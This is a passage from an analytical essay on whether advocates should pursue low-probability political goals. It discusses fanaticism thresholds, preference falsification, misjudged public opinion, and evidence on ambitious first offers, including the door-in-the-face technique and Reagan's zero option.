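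Wilkinson adds that people who reject fanaticism may have to let their choices depend on remote events that they can't affect, such as events in ancient Egypt. These arguments make fanaticism hard to refute, but they don't make paying the mugger attractive. An advocate can count a 1 in 2,000 chance without taking a side on fanaticism. Kosonen describes an older defence of expected value: over many gambles, the average result will very probably be close to the expected one. Nobody could repeat the mugging often enough for this defence to apply, but many people can campaign for policies. If advocates around the world ran 10,000 independent campaigns, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance of success, there would be a chance of over 99 per cent that at least one would succeed.

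### One advocate or a whole movement

Many political long shots have between a 1 in 100 and a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, so they pass nearly every proposed threshold, but the amount that one person adds to that chance may not. The table covers two hypothetical cases. In one, the charity has 20 staff who contribute equally to its campaign, and in the other, the whole effect comes from 1,000 people who write letters.

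| What might happen | Chance | Buffon | Condorcet | Monton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ban passes in the year of the campaign | 1 in 667 | counts | counts | counts |
| The charity's campaign makes the difference | 1 in 2,000 | counts | counts | counts |
| One staff member makes the difference | 1 in 40,000 | ignored | counts | counts |
| One letter makes the difference | 1 in 2 million | ignored | ignored | counts |

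If each staff member applied Buffon's threshold to their own work, all of them would conclude that it was pointless and stay at home. The charity would then lose a 1 in 2,000 chance, which is high enough to count under the same threshold.

Kosonen discusses a starker case, in which an asteroid is heading for Earth and many separate defence systems each have a tiny chance of hitting it. If every operator ignores that chance, the asteroid will almost certainly strike, although together they could almost certainly have stopped it. As a remedy, Kosonen considers asking whether the group's combined chance is large enough to count. In Kosonen's AI safety example, a donation of $10,000 might reduce the risk of human extinction by 1 in 10 billion, while $1 billion might reduce the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI by at least 1 in 100,000. Kosonen regards the second figure as large enough to count,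 although Buffon would have ignored it too.

Grouping people helps only if their chances are at least partly independent. If a million people paid Pascal's mugger, they would hardly be more likely to see a reward than if one did, because the mugger either has magic powers or doesn't. Campaigns for a ban fall between the mugger and asteroid cases. If there is a 90 per cent chance that a country would never accept a ban, even a movement of millions has at most a 10 per cent chance of success, though 10 per cent is still far above any proposed threshold.

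Someone then has to decide who belongs to the group. The right choice for an asteroid operator would also depend on how many other operators there were, even if they had no contact with one another. Kosonen counts this as a real drawback. It seems less troubling in politics, where the effect of one more letter does depend on how many other people write.

The alternative, applying a threshold to each person separately, has implications few people would accept. The average American voter's 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election is far below both Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds. As the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* points out, people don't usually call voting a mugging, and the case for working on some causes that are unlikely to succeed is much the same.

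A threshold could still rule out a proposal that needs many unlikely agreements. If each of the nine nuclear-armed states independently had a 1 in 10 chance of agreeing to abolish its weapons within a decade, the chance that all nine would agree would be 1 in a billion. That is below Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds, even when they are applied to the movement as a whole, but above Monton's.

### Rough estimates of large gains

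Someone who agrees that very small probabilities should count can still doubt the charity's figures. Its estimate of 5 units came from multiplying a guess about the ban's value by a guess about the campaign's effect. If the charity makes ten such estimates and picks the highest, it will probably pick one that is too high, a problem known as the optimiser's curse. Coverage Critic's *The optimizers curse wrong way reductions* (2019) discusses a remedy from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In the 2011 essay *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally*, Karnofsky argued that people should adjust such estimates towards a *prior*, which is what they would have expected before seeing the estimate. Karnofsky does not object to maximising expected value itself.

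Suppose that campaigns like the charity's usually do about 1 unit of good, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. If both this spread and the errors in the estimates follow a bell curve, the adjustment is:

> Adjusted estimate = prior average + *w* × (estimate − prior average), where *w* = spread² ÷ (spread² + error²)

| Campaign | Estimate | Typical error | *w* | Adjusted estimate |
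|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 5 | 5 | 0.04 | 1.15 |
| Licensing | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.40 |

The ban looked more than three times as good as licensing, but after the adjustment it is slightly worse. Exaggerating the ban campaign's value to 50 units, with a typical error of 50, would lower the adjusted estimate to 1.02. Pascal reasoned the same way when he trusted the mugger less as the promised sum grew.

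The result depends heavily on the prior. A bell-curve prior makes a campaign worth 50 units practically impossible. But a few campaigns seem likely to do vastly more good than the typical one, and if they do, the charity should adjust large estimates less. Karnofsky doubted that people could often use an explicit formula to make the adjustment reasonably. The charity may find it more useful to look for evidence that reduces the error, such as how legislators responded to earlier calls for a ban.

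### Wanting to make a difference

Some advocates avoid long shots because they can't bear the thought that their work will probably achieve nothing. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes wanting the world to be better from wanting to make it better oneself. The two desires often favour the same action, but they can conflict when the person is averse to risk.

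Suppose a bill worth 10 units will pass if a coin lands tails. A charity could intervene so that an improved bill, worth 11 units, passes on heads instead. The world would then have an even chance of 0 or 11 instead of 0 or 10, which is clearly better. But compared with not intervening, the charity would add 11 units on heads and lose 10 on tails. If it minds doing harm much more than it values doing good, it will not intervene.

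Greaves and colleagues also find that such preferences can be self-defeating when many people share them. Suppose 10,000 advocates can each either do 1 unit of good for certain or take an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of doing 2,000 units. If they all choose the certain option, they achieve 10,000 units. If they all take the chance, roughly 9,990 of them will individually achieve nothing, but they can expect about ten successes worth 20,000 units in total, and they have about a 93 per cent chance of exceeding 10,000.

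## Why political impossibility is often misjudged

The charity's calculations all depend on a forecast that the ban has a 0.10 per cent chance of passing this year. Such forecasts usually come from politicians, their advisers and journalists, who may say only that a ban is "politically impossible". Majone (1975), in *On the notion of political feasibility*, complained that people use the concept of political feasibility much less precisely than economic or technical feasibility, where an analyst can point to the constraint that a proposal violates.

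### Unable or unwilling

Many philosophers define feasibility by what would happen if people tried. In *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, Brennan and Southwood (2007) conclude that an action is feasible if it has a reasonable probability of success, conditional on trying. They describe a father so lazy that he will almost certainly stay in bed instead of going to his daughter's hockey game. His going is improbable but feasible, because he would very likely get there if he tried. Brain surgery is not feasible for someone with no medical training, because they would very likely fail however hard they tried.

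Gilabert and Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Political Feasibility*, distinguish a yes-or-no test of feasibility from a graded one. An outcome fails the yes-or-no test if it conflicts with a hard constraint, which Hamlin (2017), in *Feasibility Four Ways*, explains as one that nobody can breach anywhere. The graded test compares outcomes by how probable each would be if the people concerned tried to bring it about, given soft constraints, which vary with circumstances. Lawford-Smith, in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, argues that the graded test is far more useful in politics, where the task is to rank options rather than rule them out. She adds that a feasibility claim has to specify who is acting and when. For example, citizens who haven't registered can't vote today, but if registering means filling in a short online form, they can vote in the next election.

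Very few maximal proposals fail the yes-or-no test. A legislature could ban cigarettes if its members wanted to. Estlund (2020), in *Precis of Utopophobia*, says that he could easily dance like a chicken during a lecture but never will, so "won't" does not imply "can't". Deep reluctance doesn't excuse anyone either. Estlund imagines Bill, who is too selfish to bring himself to take his rubbish to the kerb. Bill still ought to do it, even if everyone in the queue behind him is just as selfish. Southwood, in *The feasibility issue*, gives a harder case, in which the swimmer Michael Phelps has a phobia of jellyfish so severe that he can't even try to save someone drowning among harmless ones. Phelps would succeed if he tried, but many people would hesitate to call the rescue feasible.

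This way of thinking suits questions of blame. If legislators could ban cigarettes and simply don't want to, they can't plead impossibility. An advocate deciding how to spend a year needs something else, as Carey (2025), in *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility*, points out, namely the actual chance of success, including the chance that anyone will try:

> Chance of adoption = chance that those with the power to adopt it try × chance that they succeed if they try

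Suppose a government that tried to ban cigarettes would succeed 60 per cent of the time, but the chance that it will try this year is 1 in 600. The ban then has a 0.10 per cent chance of success this year. Southwood thinks no government could eradicate recreational drugs, however hard it tried. Both plans have almost no chance this year, but only the ban could become likely if a few dozen people changed their minds.

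Carey's example is a campaign to abolish the death penalty. The campaigners have good reason to think that appeals to human dignity will move too few voters, and that the cost of executions will move many more. Voters could respond to the appeals to dignity, and the campaigners may blame them if they don't, but it would be irresponsible to plan as if they will.

Estlund defends demanding theories of justice, but in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy* (2011) he calls any institutional proposal worthless if it ignores how people will actually behave. He borrows the case of Professor Procrastinate, who ought to accept a book review and write it, but arguably ought to decline because he will never write it. Likewise, a government that ought to ban cigarettes and enforce the ban might do better not to pass one if it would not enforce it.

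When a proposal needs several parties, Southwood notes that they may not be able to act together even if each could do its part. For example, each of the nine nuclear-armed states could dismantle its weapons if it tried, but arranging for all of them to do so depends on inspection and trust, which no state can supply alone.

### How silence keeps a policy impossible

Sometimes people with the power to pass a policy don't try because they think nobody else would support it. Imagine a legislature where a ban needs 51 votes and 60 members would vote for it if it came to the floor. Each of the 60 thinks only a handful of colleagues agree. Nobody wants to sponsor a doomed bill, so there is no bill, and journalists who look for supporters find none. An expert who predicts every year that the ban will fail will be right every year, but that record isn't evidence of what would happen if the members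 learned each other's views.

The economist Timur Kuran built a theory of revolutions on this kind of silence. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, calls it *preference falsification* when people publicly express a preference that differs from the one they hold privately. In his model, each person weighs the rewards of standing with a side against the discomfort of saying something they don't believe. Applied to the ban, let *x* run from 0 for someone privately committed to legal sales to 1 for someone privately committed to a ban, and let *S* be the share of people whom that person expects to support the ban publicly. The person speaks up for the ban if

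> *F*(*S*) + *N*(*x*) > *f*(1 − *S*) + *N*(1 − *x*)

*F* is the social reward for siding with the ban's supporters, and *f* is the reward for siding with its opponents. Each grows with the size of the group. *N* is the satisfaction of speaking honestly, which grows as a person's public position gets closer to their private one. When *S* rises, the left side grows and the right side shrinks, so people with weaker private support begin to speak too. Each person therefore has a threshold of visible support at which they will join in. Kuran assumes that people ignore their own influence on the result, which is more realistic for one Iranian among millions than for one legislator among a hundred.

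One public statement can change what a whole committee is willing to say. Suppose all ten members privately favour the ban, but each will say so only after a certain number of other people have. The first member needs one other person to have spoken, the second needs two, and so on up to the tenth, who needs ten. Nobody speaks, because each is waiting for someone else. Then the charity's director, whom the members respect, publicly calls for a ban. The first member now speaks too, which makes two people and prompts the second member, and this continues until all ten have spoken.

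If the member who was waiting for two voices waits for three instead, the director speaks, one member follows, and nobody else does. Had a second respected outsider also spoken, all ten would still have come round. Even a secret ballot couldn't have revealed the difference between the two committees, because every member favours the ban in both. A cascade can also work against a policy that everyone publicly accepts, if it has many hidden opponents and somebody's demand to extend it prompts the first of them to object.

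Kuran's main evidence is that well-informed people with much at stake failed to see revolutions coming. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study found his position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, was publicly predicting the Shah's fall, but in the spring of 1978 he told close associates that the Shah would survive. As late as that December, his aides expected him to remain in exile and were searching for somewhere he could live after April, when France's permission for him to stay would expire. Kuran adds that a revolution exposes the grievances people had been hiding, so historians can easily explain afterwards why it had to happen and then overestimate what anyone could have known beforehand.

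The theory is much better at explaining surprises than at predicting them, because nobody can observe the thresholds beforehand. Macy and Evtushenko note that related models have informed studies of booing audiences, crime sprees and failed share offerings. That range may mean that cascades are common, or only that threshold models are easy to fit to a surprise afterwards. Even in theory, people who hide their views should usually keep hiding them. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse* (2019) reports computer simulations designed to test Kuran's explanation of why revolutionary cascades are possible but rare.

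### Errors about what other people want

Researchers can measure one part of this loop directly by asking people what they think others want and comparing the answers with polls. In *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) asked 6,119 American adults in April and May 2021 to estimate what percentage of Americans supported each of four climate policies. They compared these estimates with national polls from the same year, which the same survey company had conducted using the same policy descriptions.

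| Policy | Actual support | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Solar and wind power on public land | 80% | 43% |
| Carbon tax, with other taxes cut by the same amount | 67% | 37% |
| Green New Deal | 66% | 38% |

At least about four in five participants underestimated support for each policy. Democrats' estimates were 5 to 12 points higher than Republicans' but still far too low. People with doctorates were off by 27 points on average, barely less than the 28 points for people who never finished high school. After adjusting for several differences between respondents, the average error was 25.9 points in states with the most climate and environmental protests per person and 28.3 in states with the fewest. Visible advocacy may therefore reduce the error, though the difference is small and the data are correlational.

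Guessing may explain part of the gap between estimated and actual support. The answers clustered around 50 and 25 per cent, and anyone who guesses 50 will underestimate a policy with 67 per cent support. But guesses of 50 can't explain averages of around 40. The polls probably also overstate support for the policies. The Green New Deal's description listed jobs and a stronger economy as benefits and left out costs. Participants read the same description before estimating, so Sparkman and colleagues think the wording is unlikely to explain the gap. The wording could still make the policy look more popular than it would be after a year of hostile advertising.

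Sparkman described the trap to Princeton University (2022) as "I support this but I think other people don't". Unlike preference falsification, it doesn't require anyone to hide their views. The survey measured only the misperception, and the claim that it makes people keep quiet or conform is inferred from other research.

Politicians make similar mistakes about their own voters. Broockman and Skovron (2018), in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, surveyed 3,765 state-level politicians in 2012 and 2014 about their constituents' opinions on nine issues. Politicians in both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies, and Republicans accounted for much of the error. Because this bias runs in one political direction, it would make a carbon tax look more hopeless than it is and a plan to abolish income tax look less hopeless than it is.

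Later work disputes how general the conservative bias is. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Elites misperceive the public*, a researcher on a newer study reports a large *false consensus effect*, in which members of the elite believe the public shares their views, whatever those views are. The interviewer observes that the study gives less support to an overall conservative bias. Both biases could be present, and both are hard to remove. *Understanding and reducing biases in elite beliefs about the electorate* reports that encouraging officials not to project their own views onto voters made them less inclined to overstate support for policies they favoured, but no better at identifying what the majority wanted.

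A minister who tells the charity that "voters would never stand for it" may therefore be reporting a personal opinion. The remark is still good evidence of how the minister will act.

### Why advocates are too hopeful

Advocates are also prone to the false consensus effect. In the climate survey, very liberal participants underestimated support by 22 points and very conservative ones by 33, as one would expect if people's guesses lean towards their own views. This made supporters of climate policy less wrong than opponents, because everyone's guesses were too low. On an issue where the public is hostile, the same tendency would make supporters' guesses the least accurate. The charity's staff spend their days with people who hate cigarettes, so they may overestimate support for a ban, and they have no national poll showing that two-thirds of voters want one.

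They also learn from a biased sample of history. Lawford-Smith opens her paper with the abolition of slavery and the emancipation of women, which people at the time might well have called infeasible, before asking about factory farming and nuclear disarmament. She says only that we can make educated guesses about those. Campaigners often go further and treat past victories as a reason to expect the next one. If experts dismissed 1,000 proposals and 20 of them passed within thirty years, there would be 20 inspiring books about causes that everyone had called impossible. The description would fit the other 980 just as well. (New Zealand's generational tobacco ban would be in one of the 20 books, perhaps with a short last chapter on its repeal.)

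Kuran's revolutions have the same problem, since he chose cases in which the regime fell. Many governments that intelligence agencies called stable did stay in power. A forecaster who gives each of twenty regimes a 5 per cent chance of falling should expect about one to fall, so one surprise doesn't show that the forecasts were bad.

Most legislation fails, including legislation that nobody would call radical. The 118th US Congress, which sat from January 2023 to January 2025, enacted 274 laws, under 2 per cent of the roughly 16,000 bills its members introduced. A proposal with a 1 per cent chance is therefore not much worse off than the average bill, although the average bill is a poor comparison for anything that people are seriously trying to pass. Members introduce many bills to please a group of voters or to state a position, and the text of some failed bills becomes law inside other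 ones. Kang's study of energy proposals, which followed policies across bills, found a higher success rate of about 8 per cent, or about 30 per cent for those that reached the floor of either chamber.

### Supporters, opponents and vetoes

A policy can be popular and still lose a politician votes. Suppose that out of every 1,000 voters, 600 mildly favour the cigarette ban and 250 oppose it. If one supporter in 100 and one opponent in 10 would change their vote over it, a legislator who backs the ban gains 6 votes and loses 25. Telling this legislator that the ban has majority support will change nothing, because the legislator's caution never depended on believing the ban was unpopular.

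Some apparent misperceptions of public opinion may arise because leaders pay attention to the people who care most. Duck of Minerva's *Why do opinion leaders misjudge public attitudes* (2019) suggests that leaders may be listening to the loudest voices instead of consulting surveys. Leaders who do this still misjudge what the public thinks, but they may correctly predict who will punish them. A survey that measures only support for a policy can't show whether that prediction is right. It would also have to measure what respondents would give up for the policy, or whether they have ever based a vote on it.

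Public support for a policy does not guarantee the consent of the legislators who must pass it. In the climate survey, support for a carbon tax among Republican voters alone was higher than the average participant's estimate for the whole country. In the month the survey came out, Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest US climate law up to that time. Bloomberg (2022) called it "a strictly Democratic affair" and suggested that it might have more Republican sympathisers than the vote counts implied, but those sympathisers had no vote in the Senate. The act also relied on subsidies rather than a carbon tax, though polls showed majority support for a tax.

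Most bills in the US Senate need 60 of the 100 members to agree to end debate, so 41 can block a bill that most of the country wants. A governor can block a state bill alone, as California's did with SB 1047. If the charity's ban had an even chance in each of two chambers and a 1 in 100 chance with the governor, its overall chance would be 1 in 400. Persuading more legislators could raise that to at most 1 in 100, while persuading the governor could raise it to as much as 1 in 4.

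### What a forecaster should ask

A useful forecast for the ban would start with a date and a list of the people who have to agree. Its base rate should come from proposals at the same stage. A bill with a sponsor and a place on the floor calendar belongs with the 30 per cent, and an idea without a sponsor belongs well below the 2 per cent. The forecast should then consider why each necessary person is refusing. Someone who thinks a ban would be wrong is a much more lasting obstacle than someone who thinks it would be right but can't find allies, although both may say the same thing in public.

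Private conversations, such as the briefings that AI safety groups give lawmakers on extinction risk, can help distinguish legislators who oppose a policy from those who would support it if enough colleagues did. But politicians are often polite to visitors and may sound more supportive than they are. Asking "How would you vote if you knew it was going to pass?" is more informative than asking "Would you support this?" A promise to co-sponsor the bill once a stated number of colleagues have signed is better still, because it shows how much support the legislator needs to see first.

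Pessimistic forecasts need the same scrutiny as hopeful ones. Carey warns that they can lead people to act in ways that make better outcomes harder to reach later. They are also rarely tested, because a proposal can't succeed if nobody makes it.

Finally, the forecast has to be conditional on what the charity does. The ban may have a 0.10 per cent chance if everyone stays silent and a higher chance if the director speaks. Perhaps there is a 2 per cent chance that the legislature resembles the committee in which one voice was enough, and a ban would then have a 5 per cent chance of passing. Speaking would therefore add 0.10 percentage points, which is worth 1 unit on the charity's scale. That is twice the assumed direct effect of a year's campaign, and speaking would take only an afternoon. If the director speaks and no legislator follows, the charity should lower its 2 per cent estimate sharply.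 If one legislator follows and then nobody else does, it may be worth finding a second person whom the committee respects before giving up.

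## Large opening demands in bargaining

Suppose the health minister is drafting the shop licensing bill and asks the charity what it would support. The charity could ask for a slightly stricter bill, or it could open by demanding a ban and let the minister negotiate it down. Researchers have tested ambitious openings many times, mostly in price negotiations. Such openings tend to get better deals for the side that makes them, but they also make it less likely that the two sides reach a deal.

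### How a first offer pulls the reply

Psychologists have two main explanations of anchoring. One is *insufficient adjustment*. People start from the number they have heard, adjust it until it seems plausible, and stop there to save effort. If the charity proposes an annual licence fee of $2,000, the minister might work down and stop at $1,000. A minister who started from $200 might work up and stop at $400.

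The other is *selective accessibility*, which means that a number brings to mind the facts that fit it. A minister considering a $2,000 fee thinks of hospital bills and the cost of inspectors, while the same minister considering a $200 fee thinks of struggling corner shops.

There is much less evidence for these explanations than for anchoring itself. Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues (2025), in *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations*, gathered 90 studies of first offers and found that only 11 had measured any psychological mechanism. They then ran two experiments in which 2,121 Americans played buyers. In one, the buyers could pay at most $25 million for a pharmaceutical plant, and the seller opened at $21, $26, $31 or $36 million. Higher openings led to higher counter-offers. But buyers who faced a higher price reported thinking less about the plant's good points and felt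 they had moved further from the seller's figure. These answers came from questionnaires, which may be a poor way to detect anchoring.

The buyers also saw demanding sellers as more powerful, which helped to explain the higher counter-offers. The charity can't count on the same effect, since the minister has a fair idea of how much power the charity has.

### Better deals and more failures

Petrowsky and colleagues combined 374 effects from the 90 studies and expressed each as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two group averages in standard deviations. Compared with moderate first offers, ambitious ones raised the value of the deals reached (*g* = 1.14). If deal values follow a bell curve, the average deal after an ambitious offer is better than about 87 per cent of deals after a moderate one. Ambitious offers also reduced the number of deals (*g* = −0.42) and left recipients less satisfied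 with the outcome and the relationship (*g* = −0.40).

The benefit is probably smaller than 1.14, because journals are more likely to publish striking results. Two corrections for this bias reduced the estimate to 0.56 and 0.32, and the 0.56 was no longer clearly different from zero. The same corrections barely changed the estimates of harm. But the estimate for failed deals comes from only seven studies, so it could easily be too high or too low.

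Nearly all the evidence comes from written scenarios, laboratories and classrooms, and 357 of the 374 effects come from one-off encounters. The overall effect of first offers on deal value was smaller in more complex negotiations, at 0.71 when there were three or more issues to settle and 1.17 when there was one. A licensing bill has many clauses, so the smaller figure is the better guide. All seven studies of failed deals involved a single issue, so they can't show whether complexity also makes an *impasse*, a negotiation that ends without agreement, less likely. In the two experiments, buyers' expectations of an impasse rose slightly less in the complex negotiation, but the difference could have been due to chance.

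Real sales show the same trade-off. Martin Schweinsberg and three colleagues analysed 26 million eBay negotiations in *Understanding the first-offer conundrum* (2023). The lower a buyer's first offer was, the lower the final price, in a straight line. The risk of an impasse did not follow a straight line. ESMT Berlin (2023), the business school where Schweinsberg works, describes three zones:

| Buyer's first offer, as a share of the asking price | Risk of impasse as the offer gets lower |
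|---|---|
| 100 to 90 per cent | falls |
| 90 to 20 per cent | rises steadily |
| below 20 per cent | stays level |

Across all products, the best first offer was 80 per cent of the asking price, but it ranged from 33 to 95 per cent depending on the product, the demand for it and how much the buyer minded losing the deal. Final prices were closer to the buyer's first offer than to the seller's asking price. These buyers chose their own offers, so some of the pattern may reflect which buyers made low offers and on which products.

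Once a demand seems outrageous, the risk is already as high as it will go. An advocate in that position might be tempted to demand even more, since they may lose little by doing so.

### When the better deal is worth less

Suppose that a moderate opening would get the charity a licensing bill worth 50 units if the talks succeeded, and an ambitious one would get it a stricter bill worth 60. By a standard conversion, a *g* of −0.42 means that the odds of an impasse are multiplied by about 2.14. If the moderate opening had a 20 per cent chance of ending in an impasse, the odds would be 1 to 4, or 0.25. The ambitious opening would raise them to 0.535, a probability of about 35 per cent. The expected value would be 0.80 × 50 = 40 units for the moderate opening and 0.65 × 60 = 39 for the ambitious one, so the charity would do slightly worse on average by asking for more, even though it would get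 a better bill if the talks succeeded.

The result depends on how likely the talks were to fail anyway.

| Chance of impasse, moderate opening | Chance of impasse, ambitious opening | Expected value, moderate | Expected value, ambitious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 47.5 | 54 |
| 20% | 35% | 40 | 39 |
| 50% | 68% | 25 | 19 |

An ambitious opening demand is worthwhile when a deal is almost certain, because doubling a small risk of failure leaves it small. When agreement is already doubtful, the added risk outweighs the better terms. If the demand would make the deal a fifth more valuable, the charity gains on average as long as the chance of a deal falls by less than a sixth of its original level.

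The table assumes that an impasse leaves the charity with nothing. Negotiators with a good alternative can ask for more, because an impasse loses them less. If the charity could fall back on persuading cities to pass their own licensing rules, worth 20 units, the moderate opening in the middle row would be worth 44 units and the ambitious one 46.

In *Winning a battle but losing the war*, Maaravi, Pazy and Ganzach (2014) gave 52 business students twenty minutes to trade computer chips with one another, and told half of them to open with an extreme offer. Buyers who did so took about 54 per cent of the available profit in each deal, compared with 48 per cent for other buyers. But students who used the tactic reached an impasse in 14 per cent of their negotiations instead of 5 per cent, spent longer on each one, and closed fewer deals. Their total profit averaged 470, against 521 for the rest.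 The difference in total profit could be due to chance, but the differences in impasses and completed deals are less likely to be.

In a separate experiment, Maaravi and colleagues paired each buyer with one seller. Buyers who opened with an extreme offer paid about 8 per cent less for a plant, but their sellers were less willing to deal with them again. That reluctance would be a drawback for a charity that expects to see the same minister every year.

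### Winning a small request by losing a large one

An opening demand can also work by being refused. In the *door-in-the-face* technique, someone makes a large request, is refused, and then makes the smaller request they intended all along. Robert Cialdini and colleagues demonstrated it in 1975 at Arizona State University. They asked students on campus to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours. Before making this request, they asked some of the students to volunteer at a detention centre for two hours a week for at least two years.

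Cialdini attributed the result to *reciprocal concession*, in which a person who sees the asker retreat to a smaller request feels obliged to give way a little in return. To test whether asking twice was enough to produce the result, the researchers made a different small request of a third group before asking about the zoo trip, so these students heard two requests but no retreat.

Genschow, Westfal and colleagues (2021), in *Does social psychology persist over half a century?*, repeated the experiment in Cologne. The original had used only 72 students, while the replication approached 410 people, as Oliver Genschow explains in SPSP's *Do social psychology findings persist over time*, an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. An annotated copy of the paper on Hypothesis (2021), a site for readers' notes, gives the share who agreed to the zoo trip in each study:

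| What people heard before the zoo request | 1975 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| A much larger request, which they refused | 54.1% | 51.3% |
| A similarly small request | 33.3% | 29.6% |
| Nothing | 33.3% | 37.9% |

The technique still worked 45 years later on another continent. The gain over simply asking was smaller in Cologne, at 13 percentage points instead of 21, but that estimate is more reliable because the sample was larger. In both studies, making a small request first did not help, which supports Cialdini's explanation. However, the people in Cologne were mostly female students who had been willing to stop and talk to a stranger, and the study measured only whether they agreed to the request, not whether they carried it out.

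People who agree after a large opening demand may not follow through. The University at Buffalo reports that a review by its researchers found the technique gets people to agree to a request but is far less successful at getting them to hand over the money. A minister who promises in a meeting to toughen a licensing bill still has to do it months later, after hearing from shopkeepers.

### Whether any of this carries over to politics

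The seller of a plant has something the buyer needs, but the minister can pass or drop the licensing bill without the charity and loses nothing by ending the meeting early. Most advocates are in the charity's position, and many never get a meeting, so they are closer to outsiders than to parties in a negotiation.

Anchoring might work even without bargaining, since Maaravi and colleagues cite experiments in which arbitrary numbers swayed people who had nobody to bargain with, as well as studies of court verdicts and property valuations. A demand for a $2,000 fee could plausibly raise the minister's figure of $200 because both are on the same scale. But a ban is not a number, and nobody has shown that calling for one raises a licence fee. If the charity wants to use anchoring, it should probably ask for a high fee or a large number of inspections, which would be an ambitious version of the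 feasible measure rather than a maximal proposal.

Reciprocal concession looks more promising, because the students who asked for help with the zoo trip had no bargaining power either, but it requires a retreat. An advocate who will accept nothing less than a ban has no concession to make, so the minister has none to return. An advocate who wants a ban but would accept licensing can retreat without lying, but the minister must see the retreat as a real sacrifice. That may be difficult when the charity had no prospect of getting the ban. Giving up something the minister cares about, such as a planned advertising campaign against the government, would help.

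The same person also has to make both requests. In another of the 1975 experiments, the advantage of opening with a large request disappeared when somebody else made the smaller one. If a radical group demands a ban and a charity then asks for licensing, the charity has made no concession for the minister to return, although the demand for a ban may still make licensing look milder to the public.

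Advocates who refuse to compromise might still benefit from anchoring, because a government can move toward their position without their agreement. In the experiments by Petrowsky and colleagues, the seller was a script that never lowered its opening price. Buyers who faced a higher price still raised their bids further, but no sale took place if the bid stayed below the price. A minister, however, can enact a stricter bill over a charity's objections, and the charity then gains from an offer it rejected. This works only if the minister doesn't need the votes of the charity's allies in the legislature, because the bill may fail if they also oppose it.

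Offence is harder to predict. In two experiments, Schweinsberg, Ku and colleagues (*Starting high and ending with nothing*, 2012) found that extreme offers offended powerful and weak negotiators equally, but the weak ones were more likely to walk away. A minister is usually the stronger party, so a charity's extreme demand may be somewhat less likely to end the talks. But an offended minister who keeps negotiating can still give the charity less next time.

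The tobacco companies will also make demands. *Optimizing Counteroffers* (Teichmann, Petrowsky and colleagues, 2025) found in the eBay records that buyers who answered a seller's first offer with an ambitious counter-offer got better prices. If the charity's call for a ban prompts the industry to call for no regulation at all, the two anchors may cancel out and leave only the ill feeling. In the chip market, 15 per cent of negotiations ended in an impasse when both sides opened with extreme offers, compared with 7 per cent when one side did and 4 per cent when neither did.

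On balance, the experiments give the charity little reason to expect that demanding a ban will lead to a stricter licence. They are more useful to parties that take part in the negotiations and have something to trade, such as governments negotiating over weapons.

### The zero option

In 1979, NATO decided to station 572 American intermediate-range missiles in Western Europe, starting in 1983, unless talks with the Soviet Union made them unnecessary. The Soviet Union was already deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach any Western European capital. In November 1981, President Ronald Reagan offered to cancel the American deployment if the Soviet Union dismantled all its SS-20s and its older missiles of similar range. This offer became known as the *zero option*.

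The Soviet Union would have given up hundreds of working missiles in return for a promise not to install any. Reagan's secretary of state, Alexander Haig, argued against the proposal and later wrote that it was absurd to expect Moscow to accept it. Critics widely called it non-negotiable, and many suspected that Richard Perle, the Pentagon official who championed it, wanted Moscow to refuse so that the United States could install the new missiles. Reagan himself seems to have wanted to eliminate the missiles, so the demand could be sincere for him even if it was a tactic for some of the people who drafted it.

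The critics were right for several years. In July 1982, the American negotiator Paul Nitze and his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, sketched a compromise during a walk in the woods near Geneva. It would have left each side with 75 launchers in Europe, but both governments turned it down. In March 1983, Reagan offered an interim agreement at equal levels above zero, which the Soviets also rejected. When the first American missiles arrived in November, the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks.

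Talks resumed in March 1985, the month Mikhail Gorbachev took power. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, he and Reagan nearly agreed to remove these missiles from Europe, but Gorbachev insisted on linking the deal to limits on Reagan's missile defence programme. He dropped that condition in February 1987 and agreed in July to eliminate the missiles worldwide. The two leaders signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December. It banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, which went further than Reagan's original offer. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

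The other side eventually accepted the entire opening demand, which anchoring does not explain well because it usually pulls a settlement only part of the way towards the demand. Reciprocal concession is no better an explanation, since Reagan's one large concession, in 1983, got nothing in return.

Supporters of the deployment have a better explanation, which is that the missiles gave the United States something to trade. The Pershing II could reach Soviet territory within minutes, and it is hard to see why any Soviet leader would have made concessions to remove missiles that had not been deployed. But when the missiles arrived in 1983, Moscow left the talks, and any pressure they created took more than three years and a change of Soviet leader to have its effect.

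That delay is the main evidence for crediting Gorbachev. He wanted to cut military spending and improve relations with the West, and in 1988 he announced large troop cuts that no treaty required. He might therefore have removed the SS-20s whatever Washington had asked for in 1981. The strongest counterargument is that Gorbachev needed a proposal to accept, and the Americans could not easily withdraw a simple one they had already made in public. Some Western officials had second thoughts when he accepted it. A total ban was also easier to verify than a ceiling, because any missile an inspector found would be a violation.

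The deployments and Gorbachev probably both mattered, and one case can't show how much the size of the opening demand added to them. If Reagan had opened with equal ceilings, he might have got a weaker treaty in 1982, or no treaty until Gorbachev came along. The zero option does show that experienced officials can be wrong about what is non-negotiable when they treat the other side's current leaders as permanent. (The treaty was not permanent either. The United States withdrew in 2019, after accusing Russia of breaking it.)

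### The Baruch Plan

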